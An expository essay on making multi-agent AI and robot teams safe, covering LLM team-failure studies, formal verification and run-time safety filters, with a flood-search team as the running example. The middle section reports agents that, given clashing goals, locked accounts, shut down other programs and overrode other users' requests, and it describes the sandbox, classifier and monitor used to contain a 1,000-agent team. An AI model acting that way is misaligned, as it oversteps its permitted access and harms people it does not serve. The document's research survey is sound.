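*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Stoica, 2025) catalogues failures in teams of agents. Human experts helped to analyse 150 records of such teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of results. The experts agreed closely on how to label the failures. The full dataset has more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks, and a language model did the large-scale labelling.

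The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old, and the tasks were coding, mathematics and general computer work. The frequency of each failure has probably changed. The list is still useful as a source of failures to consider in a hazard analysis, since a lost condition or an unchecked report can happen with any model.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams of agents do better than a single agent. They compared five arrangements on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the most capable of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent.

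| Arrangement | How the agents work together | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Agents work separately and software joins their answers | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | A lead agent assigns work and checks the answers | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | A lead agent, plus some messages between the others | 45.2% | 44.3 |

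The averages combine tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, while every kind of team did worse, with success rates between 17.0% and 34.6%. Each step depended on the one before, so there was little work to divide. In one example, one agent researched a recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could see, and only the third did necessary work.

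The flood search has both kinds of task. A team can split up 200 roofs fairly easily. To get a vehicle through a ford, somebody has to check the water, post a drone, send the vehicle and confirm that it is out, in that order. These results suggest giving a sequence like that to one agent.

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and that central coordination reduced this to 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of extra work, taken from the agents' records, rather than comparisons of failure rates. According to the table, independent teams failed at 63.0% of tasks and single agents at 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. When the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

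Their most robust finding is that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent can do more than about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, more tasks pass that level. But the finding depends on the fixed computing budget, which left each agent in a larger team with less computing power. In the flood search, each drone brings its own computer, so adding a drone doesn't take computing power from the others.

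### If one member is wrong

Suppose three drones, each with its own agent, inspect a bridge. One has a damaged camera and reports that the bridge is intact. If software only joins the three reports, as it did for the independent teams, the false report goes unchecked to whoever is planning the route. A lead agent could detect the disagreement and send a fourth drone.

The experiments give some support for this. Agents omitted information they needed in 24.1% of cases in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised teams. But more communication didn't always help. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicts over who does what, rose from 1.8% in centralised teams to 12.4% in hybrid ones. These mistakes arose during ordinary work, whereas a damaged camera gives the same wrong answer every time, so asking the same drone again wouldn't expose the fault.

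A faulty lead is a different problem, because every other member acts on its instructions. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on web research, centralised teams with a weak lead and strong members did better than those with a strong lead and weak members. In a further set of mixed teams, though, the centralised ones scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only strong models.

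A weak lead may do less harm in web research, where strong members can still find the right page, than in the flood search, where the lead can send all six vehicles to the wrong side of the river. Engineers could test this by giving the lead a false road report and counting how many vehicles move before anyone notices the error.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and warned that, under a fixed budget, each agent has very little capacity to reason once a team grows beyond three or four. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how, a year later, a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them. Anthropic's first version of the proof had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days.

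One agent led 999 helpers. They received 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier project to build on. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The database mattered because early attempts at the original proof had failed when the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively.

Shared equipment also caused trouble. When Anthropic ran about 100 agents on a single machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own virtual machine removed that common dependency.

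Each agent worked in a sealed environment with no internet access. An automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. Martin notes that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

A larger budget helps explain why this team could be so much bigger. It used about a third of the original project's 6 billion output tokens (the fragments of text that models produce), or about 2 million per agent. Kim and colleagues' trials averaged 4,800 for a whole team. The work also suited a large team, since many statements could go to different agents and a computer could check every proof. A flood team could fairly easily set up a similar shared database, but it has no equivalent of the proof checker.

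### When agents agree for the wrong reasons

Newer models still have trouble when there is no clear leader or automatic check. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must interact as long-lived peers, each with its own goals.

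*你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026) summarises the experiments in Chinese. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 software projects and discussed their findings on a shared forum. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computing. Much of the difference arose because the coordinated team searched more of the code. In the parts that both searched, they used about the same amount of computing per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so each method found flaws that the other missed.

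Other experiments exposed weaknesses that tests of a single agent would miss. Agents built on the same model tended to make the same decisions, which could cause congestion when they all tried to get the same thing. When each agent held a different piece of the evidence, most groups struggled to combine it. The best result was about 85% correct, worse than a single agent could do with all the information.

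Similar agents can also give an operator false confidence, because their agreement looks the same whether or not their errors are independent. Suppose an agent judges correctly 80% of the time whether a road is passable. If three agents make independent errors, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, such as mistaking still brown water for mud, the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

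A vote can even suppress the right answer. If one agent has the reading from the river gauge and two have pictures of a dry road, the majority will favour sending the vehicle. According to 冷眸, making agents more sceptical led them to reject correct objections, while making them more open left them easier to manipulate.

More capable agents could also make a conflict worse. When given clashing goals, some of these agents locked accounts or shut down other programs before working out what was causing the problem. In the flood search, an agent might ground another operator's drone because the drone keeps getting in its way.

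That could happen if each of the three operators had a separate agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of arrangement with simulated users and leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had an agent than when one agent served everybody. Agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests and made unsupported claims about other people, although the problems varied by model and environment.

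The remedies varied too. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when agents shared a budget. In a group food order, the most useful change was to stop an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. A similar rule in the flood search could stop an agent from sending a vehicle until it had read every message about the road. Agents from the two drone makers would raise a further difficulty because they belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, provides a framework for that situation.

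### From code to floodwater

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks done on computers, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks include no control of robots. Some of the failures should carry over to robots because they concern how agents share information, but the success rates are much less likely to. For example, an agent can lose a condition from an order to cross a river just as it can from an order to edit a file.

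One reason is that software agents can usually try again. If an agent has a 50% chance of proving a statement, and a computer rejects every wrong proof, ten independent attempts give it a 99.9% chance of success. The failed attempts use only time and computing. A vehicle that drives into deep water can't try again, so an agent with an excellent record on software could still be unsafe in the flood.

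Checking an order beforehand is also harder than checking a command on a computer. Software can examine a file before an agent changes it, but checking whether a vehicle can cross a ford requires knowing how deep the water will be when the vehicle arrives.

A language model coordinating a team also has little time to think. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain’t Waymo* (Walford, 2026) describes how three researchers had leading language models drive a Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park. The car moved in short lurches. Pausing to think may be acceptable in an empty car park, but not when a drone is heading for a power cable.

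Teams can take longer still. Kim and colleagues report an average of 7.2 turns for a single agent and 27.7 for a centralised team. If each turn takes 3 seconds and the turns happen one after another, the single agent would finish in about 22 seconds and the team in about 83. Working in parallel would shorten the team's time, and newer models may need fewer turns. Even so, simpler software on board each machine should handle collision avoidance.

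The closest evidence for physical teams comes from the simulated robot tasks described in the previous section. Teams using two recent models did well on the easy version without central control, which is better than the older results would suggest. However, mistakes in these simulations could not harm anyone.

A language model can therefore be most useful where its mistakes are easy to reverse and there is time to notice them. The flood team could let the orchestrator send a drone to photograph a roof without an operator's approval, provided the drone isn't already watching a crossing. Before the orchestrator sends a vehicle into water, an operator should have to look at the latest picture of the ford and approve the crossing.

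## Can proofs about the parts be combined into a proof about the team?

An operator who approves each crossing can catch some of an orchestrator's mistakes, but engineers want stronger evidence that no vehicle in the flood search can end up in deep water. A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence than testing because it covers every situation its model allows, not just the ones somebody tries. But the model of a whole team is usually far too big to check directly.

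### Why nobody can check every state

Model checking is an automatic way to prove that a system has a given property. Engineers model the system as a set of states and the steps between them, then specify the property, such as "no vehicle is in the ford unless a drone is watching". The software checks every state the model can reach. If a state breaks the property, the software reports the sequence of steps that leads there, called a counterexample. Otherwise, the property holds for the model, although the model may differ from the real machines.

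Suppose each machine has 10 modes, such as searching, hovering and returning. Two machines have 100 joint states, and 30 machines have 10³⁰. Software that checked a billion states per second would need about 30 trillion years to check them all. Engineers call this growth in the number of states state explosion. If each machine could also be in any of 100 squares on a map, the total would rise to 10⁹⁰, not counting messages in transit or the 3 operators.

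Model checkers can use compact formulas that describe many states at once, instead of listing states one at a time. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, say such tools can handle around 10¹⁵ states and beyond. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) explains that when members are indistinguishable, only the number in each state matters. Thirty identical machines with 10 modes each then have about 212 million combinations instead of 10³⁰. But the flood team has three kinds of machine, in groups of 12, 12 and 6, and counting each group separately gives about 430 trillion combinations, two million times as many.

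### Proving the parts separately

Assume-guarantee reasoning lets engineers avoid building the joint model. They prove a contract for each component and then combine the results. A contract is usually written ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩, which means that component C guarantees G as long as assumption A holds.

Suppose a drone measures the water level while a ground vehicle crosses a ford. Four statements matter:

- W: the wind is below 12 metres per second, the drone has enough battery and the radio link works;
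- R: a correct, up-to-date reading of the water level reaches the vehicle at least every 5 seconds;
- F: the river rises by no more than 0.5 cm per second;
- S: the vehicle is never in water deeper than 50 cm.

The rule for combining the contracts is:

⟨W⟩ drone ⟨R⟩

⟨R and F⟩ vehicle ⟨S⟩

Therefore ⟨W and F⟩ drone and vehicle together ⟨S⟩

The drone's maker can prove its contract without knowing anything about the vehicle. To prove its own contract, the vehicle's maker has to calculate how high the water can get before the vehicle is out. Suppose the vehicle enters only if the latest reading is below 35 cm, leaves as soon as a reading reaches 35 cm, and needs up to 20 seconds to get out. The water can rise 2.5 cm between readings and another 10 cm while the vehicle leaves, so it reaches at most 47.5 cm.

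R drops out of the combined result because the drone supplies it, but W and F remain because neither machine controls the weather or the river.

This saves a lot of checking. If the drone and the vehicle have 1,000 states each, the joint model could have a million, while the separate models have 2,000 in total. The team could also use the other maker's drone without repeating the proof about the vehicle, as long as the new drone meets the same contract.

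### How the reasoning breaks

Contracts with circular assumptions can all be satisfied and still fail to keep the team safe. Suppose two drones share a narrow gap between buildings, and each guarantees to stay out as long as the other does. If both enter at once, they may collide without either breaking its contract, because each one's assumption was false. Under the definition in *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, a run satisfies a contract whenever the assumption implies the guarantee, so any run in which the assumption fails satisfies the contract.

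Engineers can repair this by taking time into account. If both drones start outside the gap, and each must stay out at the next moment as long as both have stayed out so far, neither can be the first to enter, but this also means that neither ever uses the gap.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) address this loss in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. If each agent may only make choices that are safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0. But if one commits to 0, the other can safely choose 1. They note that an earlier method required the agents to be ordered so that each relied only on commitments made before its own. Their method checks all the commitments together, so agents can rely on one another in a circle and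 the proof remains sound.

Contracts also fail when nobody checks their assumptions. If a dam upstream opens its gates and the river rises by 1 cm per second, the water at the ford could reach 60 cm while both machines still satisfy their contracts. A person or a program has to monitor how fast the river is rising during the search. Software agents can have the same problem. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that guarantees to issue refunds only within an authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid authorisation. If that service supplies the wrong limit, the agent can keep its guarantee and still pay out too much.

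Some guarantees hold only on average. Suppose 99% of the drone's readings arrive on time. A one-minute crossing needs 12 readings, and if delays are independent, all 12 arrive on time in only 89% of crossings. Delays may also cluster. One 15-minute outage every 25 hours fits the same 99% figure, but a vehicle that crosses during the outage gets no readings. The contract should therefore give a probability for a whole crossing.

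Engineers also need to be careful when they combine probabilities. If each of 30 machines has at most a 0.1% chance of breaking its contract during a search, the chance that at least one does so is at most 3%, however the failures are related. But if two drones are watching the same ford, engineers can't multiply their failure rates to get the chance that both fail, because fog could blind both.

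The hardest gaps to find are dependencies that no contract mentions. Suppose two makers each supply a fleet of 12 drones, and each fleet needs 60% of the same radio channel, or 120% in total. Each maker proves that its drones keep their distance, using a model in which they have the channel to themselves. Comparing the contracts wouldn't reveal the conflict, because neither maker had any reason to include the channel.

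### Proofs for any number of members

A proof about a team of 30 machines may not hold for 29 or 40, which matters when members join or leave. Researchers can sometimes find a cutoff, a team size at which the result of checking one team also holds for every larger team.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio considered identical robots on separate tracks. Each robot's position sensor could be wrong by one place, and each robot had to stop in a goal region covering positions 2 to 4. They asked whether a robot that has stopped can know that every other robot is in the region. The property concerns two robots at a time, so the cutoff is two. Extra robots can copy one of the two already in the model, so they add no new behaviour that matters to the property. The software checked two robots in under 0.1 seconds, which proved the property for any number of robots. In a direct check of 90 robots, it hadn't finished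 building the model after an hour.

No algorithm can take any design and always correctly determine whether a property holds for every team size. Apt and Kozen (1986) proved this result, known as undecidability, in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*. *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) notes that the result is true even if each member has only finitely many states. Roughly, a large enough team can act as a computer, with each member storing a piece of the memory. Checking whether a team of some size reaches a bad state can then amount to checking whether a program ever halts, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

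The result doesn't rule out a proof for a particular design. For a fixed team of 30 machines with finitely many states, the only obstacle is the number of states. Researchers therefore look for restricted kinds of team that software can check at any size.

*Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (Roupin, 2026) studies identical members that share counters starting at zero. In the flood search, a counter might record how many roofs need a second look. A drone adds one when it sees an unclear roof, subtracts one when it goes to take the second look, and flies home if the counter is at zero. Roupin asked whether some number of members could bring one or all of them into a given state. The question is undecidable in general, but software can answer it efficiently if there is only one counter or if members never test whether a counter is at zero. Adding to a counter can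 stop another drone from acting only if drones make this test, as when one drone's report of an unclear roof stops another from going home.

Other work allows more than one kind of agent. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Precise (0,1)-Counter Abstraction* (2024) describes cutoffs for one controller with many identical users. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) models teams of unknown size built from a set of templates. Its example is a robot swarm attacking a defended position.

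| Kind of team | What researchers can check for any number | Obstacle in the flood search |
|---|---|---|
| Identical members that act one at a time or all together | Properties about a few members at a time | The team has three kinds of machine |
| One controller and many identical users | Some properties, through a cutoff | Three operators and a centre may give orders |
| Identical members with one shared counter | Whether one or all can reach a given state | The team shares roofs, roads, chargers and radio channels |
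| Identical members with several counters but no test for zero | Whether one or all can reach a given state | "Go home when no roofs are left" needs the test |
| Members built from a few templates | Whether a bad state is reachable | Each maker must supply an accurate model of its machines |

The templates come closest to describing the flood team, which would need one for each make of drone and one for the ground vehicles, but a proof based on them would cover only what they include. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's robots can't collide because each has its own track, whereas drones over a flooded town share airspace, and each extra drone takes up more of it.

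### A swarm in a cloakroom

If no single method is strong enough, engineers can apply several to the same system and compare the results. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, call this a corroborative approach. Each of their five robots wandered a cloakroom at random until it found one of three carriers, then lifted it and took it to a delivery area. No robot was supposed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one was allowed in the amber zone around it.

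The researchers studied the swarm at four levels:

- a formal model of the whole swarm, which tracked how many robots were searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding something;
- 1,000 runs in a simple simulator;
- 10 runs in a detailed simulator with realistic physics and noise;
- 5 runs with real robots, which an external camera system tracked.

Each run lasted 200 seconds. The researchers used the simulation results to fill in the formal model, then checked about 55 properties with PRISM, a model checker that can also calculate probabilities. The swarm broke the fire-exit rule at every level. In one counterexample from the simple simulator's data, a robot was in the red zone by time step 11, about 11 seconds into the run.

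The violation appeared at every level, but its size differed. On average, there was a robot in the red zone for 46 seconds in the detailed simulator and 73 seconds in the physical trials. More than one robot was in the amber zone for 11 seconds in the simulator and 44 seconds in the trials. A designer who relied on the simulator would have known that the rule failed but underestimated crowding near the exit by a factor of four. The physical figures are uncertain because there were only five runs and the cameras lost sight of a robot for up to 22.8 seconds at a time.

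The model checking also showed that robots in the simple simulator spent more time avoiding things than working. Feedback from the verification engineers led the designers to add a separate drop-off state, which the simulator had lacked.

The agreement between the four results is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The formal model used averages from the simulations, so its results could hardly contradict theirs, and it couldn't reveal a rare behaviour that no simulation had produced. The swarm also broke a rule, which a single bad run is enough to show. Showing that a safe swarm follows the rule would be harder, because a few good runs wouldn't be enough. A useful next test would be to apply the method to a swarm with the beacon that Abeywickrama and colleagues proposed to keep robots away from the exit.

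### Putting a pilot in the proof

The cloakroom had no operator, but *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) included a person in the proof. The paper studied a human pilot and a software co-pilot flying a small passenger aircraft over a city. In one scenario, tall buildings made satellite positioning unreliable. The co-pilot detected that the satellite position disagreed with two other sensors and recommended a change, and the pilot made the final decision.

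The researchers wrote contracts for both the co-pilot and the pilot. The co-pilot had to compare the sensors, report any that were unreliable and keep using the current sensor unless the pilot agreed to switch. The pilot had to answer each alert with "agree" or "disagree" at the next time step. The paper puts the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because engineers can't impose requirements on a person as they can on software. But a screen can enforce some of them, for example by disabling the button for aborting a landing when the aircraft isn't landing.

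The researchers proved nine properties of the team from these contracts. One was that the active sensor doesn't change if the pilot disagrees with the alert. They then translated the co-pilot's program into the language of another model checker and checked the program itself.

This work exposed nine errors: five in the co-pilot's design, one in its requirements, one in the pilot's requirements and two in the translation. The co-pilot missed the pilot's choice after an aborted landing, for example, and could set the throttle above its maximum. A wrongly declared variable caused the software to prove properties that were false.

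The most revealing error was in the link between the two proofs. The team's proof required the co-pilot to check that a new sensor was reliable before recommending it, but the program didn't do this. The researchers found the mismatch when they compared the requirements with the program. If they had only proved the team's properties, the proof would have been valid but wouldn't have applied to the actual co-pilot.

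The proof also assumes that the pilot answers, but it doesn't require the answer to be right. If the pilot wrongly rejects an alert, the aircraft stays on a bad sensor and every property still holds. If the pilot doesn't answer at all, the co-pilot's rule also leaves the bad sensor in use. The original study left late and missing answers to future work. Davis's *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* describes how the project later analysed delayed responses as faults. The researchers also let the co-pilot learn when the pilot wanted a warning, then proved its requirements again.

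A proof that depends on the operator is still useful, because it specifies what the operator must do, and engineers can measure whether the operator does it. But the operator may fail to do it just when the proof matters most. Suppose an operator in the flood search answers 99% of alerts in time on an ordinary day but only 70% during a surge. If the surge brings 20 alerts, the operator will miss the deadline for about 6 of them, and the proof will not cover those.

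Engineers could therefore prove a second, weaker property that holds whatever the operator does. If a ground vehicle stays on the bank until somebody approves the crossing, an operator's failure to respond can't send it into the water. This rule wouldn't protect the vehicle from a hasty approval, and an equivalent rule is harder to find for an aircraft, which can't wait in mid-air indefinitely.

### Learned components and larger teams

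Contracts are harder to prove for machines that learn, because nobody wrote the rules they follow. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) split a team's task into contracts, each with a time limit and a required probability of success. Their software assigns the contracts to agents, trains the agents, measures how well they do and reassigns the work until the team's overall probability of success is high enough.

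In one test, a knight, a rook and a king, each limited to its own chess moves, had to press plates to open gates so that the king could reach a throne. The contracts let the knight press a plate early, when only the knight could jump the walls, and let the rook press the same plate later. The final teams succeeded every time across three small benchmarks with five training runs each. Comparable methods took roughly 7 to 11 times as long to train.

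The more steps a task has, the more reliable each step must be. If failures are independent and all 10 steps of a task must succeed, each step needs about a 99.9% chance of success for the team to have a 99% chance overall. With 100 steps, each needs about 99.99%. Klukas and Neary measured success in trials rather than proving it for every possible run.

Their method also assumes that idle agents don't interfere with working ones. This is true in the chess maze, where pieces can share a square, but not in the flood search, where an idle vehicle on a single-lane road blocks the other five.

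Software by Adalat and colleagues works out in advance which actions are safe under the agreed commitments and lets each agent choose only from those, so they don't have to prove anything about what an agent has learned. The guarantee depends on the list of permitted actions and on the model it is based on, which has to be finite and accurate about anything that affects safety.

Another way to handle a larger team is to prove safety for only a short period at a time. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026), drones repeatedly checked the next 4 seconds. Each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach and sent the box to the others. The drones treated any overlap between two boxes as a possible collision.

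The researchers made 140 outdoor drone flights, including six swarm flights with eight drones, and the swarm avoided all collisions. Each check took about half a second, and broadcasting the boxes took 300 to 500 milliseconds of that. If broadcasting time grew in proportion to the number of drones, it would reach 0.9 to 1.5 seconds for the 24 drones in the flood search. Radio capacity could therefore limit such a swarm before computing power does. Few studies fly enough drones outdoors to find such a limit. Of 330 swarm papers that Phillips and colleagues surveyed, 8% included any outdoor experiment and only 1% used more than three drones outdoors.

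### What practitioners still can't do

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report, says it is "largely unsolved" how to ensure that a system's properties still hold when engineers combine symbolic reasoning, machine learning and physical processes. It also says that contracts between such components remain underdeveloped. Researchers can prove some things about a neural network in isolation, but they don't yet know how to turn those results into guarantees for the whole system.

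Part of the difficulty is stating what a learned component should guarantee. The report describes a vehicle that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. A flood drone could similarly mistake a coat on a roof for a person. Engineers can write "report every person" in a contract, but they can't easily define a person in terms of pixels, so they have no precise property to prove.

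Participants in the report's June 2024 workshop judged that languages for writing component contracts would take another 10 to 20 years, and certified systems that combine learning with symbolic reasoning more than 20. The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem described in the previous section suggests that writing and checking proofs could become easy much sooner. But making proofs easier won't establish how fast the river can rise or whether an operator will answer in time.

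Participants also lacked a way to combine different kinds of evidence. Engineers might use model checking for the drone's mission software, a neural-network tool for its camera and trials for the operator. Each method may give a different degree of confidence, and the report raises the question of whether they verify the same property. Engineers have to settle that question before the results can support a single assurance case. In the crossing example, the drone's maker might prove that the drone sends a reading every 5 seconds, while the vehicle's proof assumes that one arrives. Both proofs would be correct, but neither would cover the case where a message is lost.

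## Can safety be enforced while the team is operating?

A proof that depends on messages arriving no longer guarantees a vehicle's safety if those messages stop during operation, so the team also needs run-time assurance, which intervenes when a machine is about to become unsafe.

In a well-known example from May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed only a prediction that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, and no information about the pilot.

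### An untrusted controller and a trusted backup

The F-16 system follows a design called Simplex, which has four parts:

- a primary controller, which does the work but is too complex to verify fully, such as a neural network or a person;
- a backup controller, which does something simple and safe, such as stopping;
- a monitor, which predicts whether the machine is about to break a safety limit;
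- a switch, which passes on the primary controller's commands until the monitor predicts a problem, and then passes on the backup's.

The reference form of Simplex for drones is F3269, a standard that ASTM International first published in 2017. Simplex appeals to regulators because engineers can concentrate on verifying the monitor, switch and backup. They don't have to repeat that work if the maker later replaces the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues report that a second version of the standard allowed other kinds of safety filter.

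The hardest part is deciding when to switch. Suppose a ground vehicle in the flood search is driving towards the river at 3 metres per second and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 4.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks five times a second, the vehicle can travel 0.6 metres between checks, so the switch has to happen at least 5.1 metres from the water. A vehicle moving at that speed 3 metres from the water is already unsafe, because it can't stop in time. The safe set contains only the states from which the vehicle can stay out of the water from then on.

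Engineers can work out the safe set in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup at each step to check whether it would still work. Simulation handles changes better, such as a new obstacle, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the primary controller. If they return it as soon as the vehicle is safe, the vehicle may repeatedly creep forward and brake.

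A backup that acts too early can be a problem too. The designers of the F-16's backup ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded from the results that pilots wouldn't consider the system a nuisance if it acted with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

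Some designs include extra monitors. A failure monitor stops the backup from acting on an outdated sensor reading. An interlock monitor blocks a manoeuvre that would be dangerous in the machine's current situation, such as a sudden movement while it is attached to another machine. An interlock might have prevented the June 2025 accident off California, in which a drone boat under tow accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, but only if the drone boat had some way to detect that it was under tow.

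### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex replaces the primary controller's command completely. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. It is a number, *h*, that measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The filter lets the margin shrink, but only at a limited rate:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

Here α is a positive number that engineers choose. As *h* gets smaller, the filter lowers the maximum rate at which it can fall, so *h* never drops below zero. Among the commands that satisfy this rule, the filter picks the one closest to the primary controller's command.

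For example, suppose a slow robot can change speed almost instantly and *h* is its distance from a wall. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but at only 1 metre per second from 2 metres away. If the primary controller commands 3 metres per second, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 10 metres and reduces it to 1 metre per second at 2 metres.

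Researchers disagree about which approach is smoother. Hobbs and colleagues say that switching can produce abrupt movements and wear out parts, and that barrier functions avoid this. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering, or rapid switching back and forth, as a problem with barrier functions. It favors Simplex for machines with little computing power. Which is smoother probably depends on how noisy the sensors are and how often the filter recalculates.

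### Twenty metres or a hundred?

*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) adapted barrier functions to robots that differ in how quickly they can brake. Its filter limits how fast two robots may approach each other, based on the distance between them and their combined braking ability.

Suppose two drones are flying towards each other at 10 metres per second each, so the gap closes at 20 metres per second. One can brake at 8 m/s² and the other at 2. Leaving aside any extra safety margin, the distance they need is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the combined braking:

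20²/(2 × (8 + 2)) = 20 metres

Now suppose the stronger drone runs another maker's software, which is designed for the weaker drone to yield. Only the weaker drone brakes, and the distance they need grows to 20²/(2 × 2) = 100 metres, five times as much as before, even though both drones are working as designed.

Braking in this formula means accelerating away from the other drone, which can involve flying backwards. In the 100-metre case, the weaker drone has to stop and then back away until it matches the other's speed. If it only stopped, the other would hit it. A half-second delay before anyone reacts adds 10 metres in every case:

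| What the drones do | Distance needed | With a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Both accelerate away from each other | 20 m | 30 m |
| Only the stronger drone does | 25 m | 35 m |
| Each brakes to a halt | 31 m | 41 m |
| Only the weaker drone does | 100 m | 110 m |

Wang and colleagues divide the work according to ability, so the stronger drone would do 80% of the avoiding. They tested the method on three small robots and a large one that could accelerate a quarter as hard, the same ratio as in the example. When the four met in the middle of the test area, the small robots turned aside while the large one kept going.

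A robot may not know how well its neighbours can brake. Wang and colleagues proved that the robots stay safe if each one underestimates the others' braking ability. A robot can start with the lowest plausible estimate and raise it after seeing a neighbour accelerate harder than that estimate allows.

However, the proof requires both robots to run the filter. A drone that waits for others to yield does nothing to avoid a collision, even if its neighbours have seen it brake hard before. The two makers in the flood search would have to agree on who gives way, or each would have to assume that the other won't. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for teams working among machines they can't control, but demonstrates it only in simulation.

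### What goes wrong as the team grows

A filter for the whole team has to consider every pair of machines. Three machines form 3 pairs, 20 form 190 and the flood team's 30 form 435. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports timings for a central filter that had 50 milliseconds to correct each round of commands. The calculation took 0.3 milliseconds for 3 robots and 16.9 for 20. If the time keeps growing in proportion to the number of pairs, 30 robots would need about 39 milliseconds.

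Collecting the data could take even longer, as broadcasting did in the outdoor flights described in the previous section. In a large team, each machine therefore has to do most of its filtering on board, using information about its neighbours.

The rules may also conflict. Suppose a drone is flying between two others along a narrow street. To stay clear of the one behind, it must accelerate at 1 m/s² or more, and to stay clear of the one ahead, it must decelerate at 2 m/s² or more. It can obey either rule, but not both at once. For robots with momentum, Gadipudi and colleagues let their training filter break a rule at a penalty, so it always produces a command, but that command may be unsafe. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that such conflicts get worse when machines join, leave or regroup during operation.

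Deadlock is the opposite problem: every rule holds but nothing moves. Two ground vehicles that meet on a single-lane road may both stop and wait indefinitely. This wastes time, but two hovering drones that block each other will eventually run out of power. Wang and colleagues left deadlock and conflicting rules for future work.

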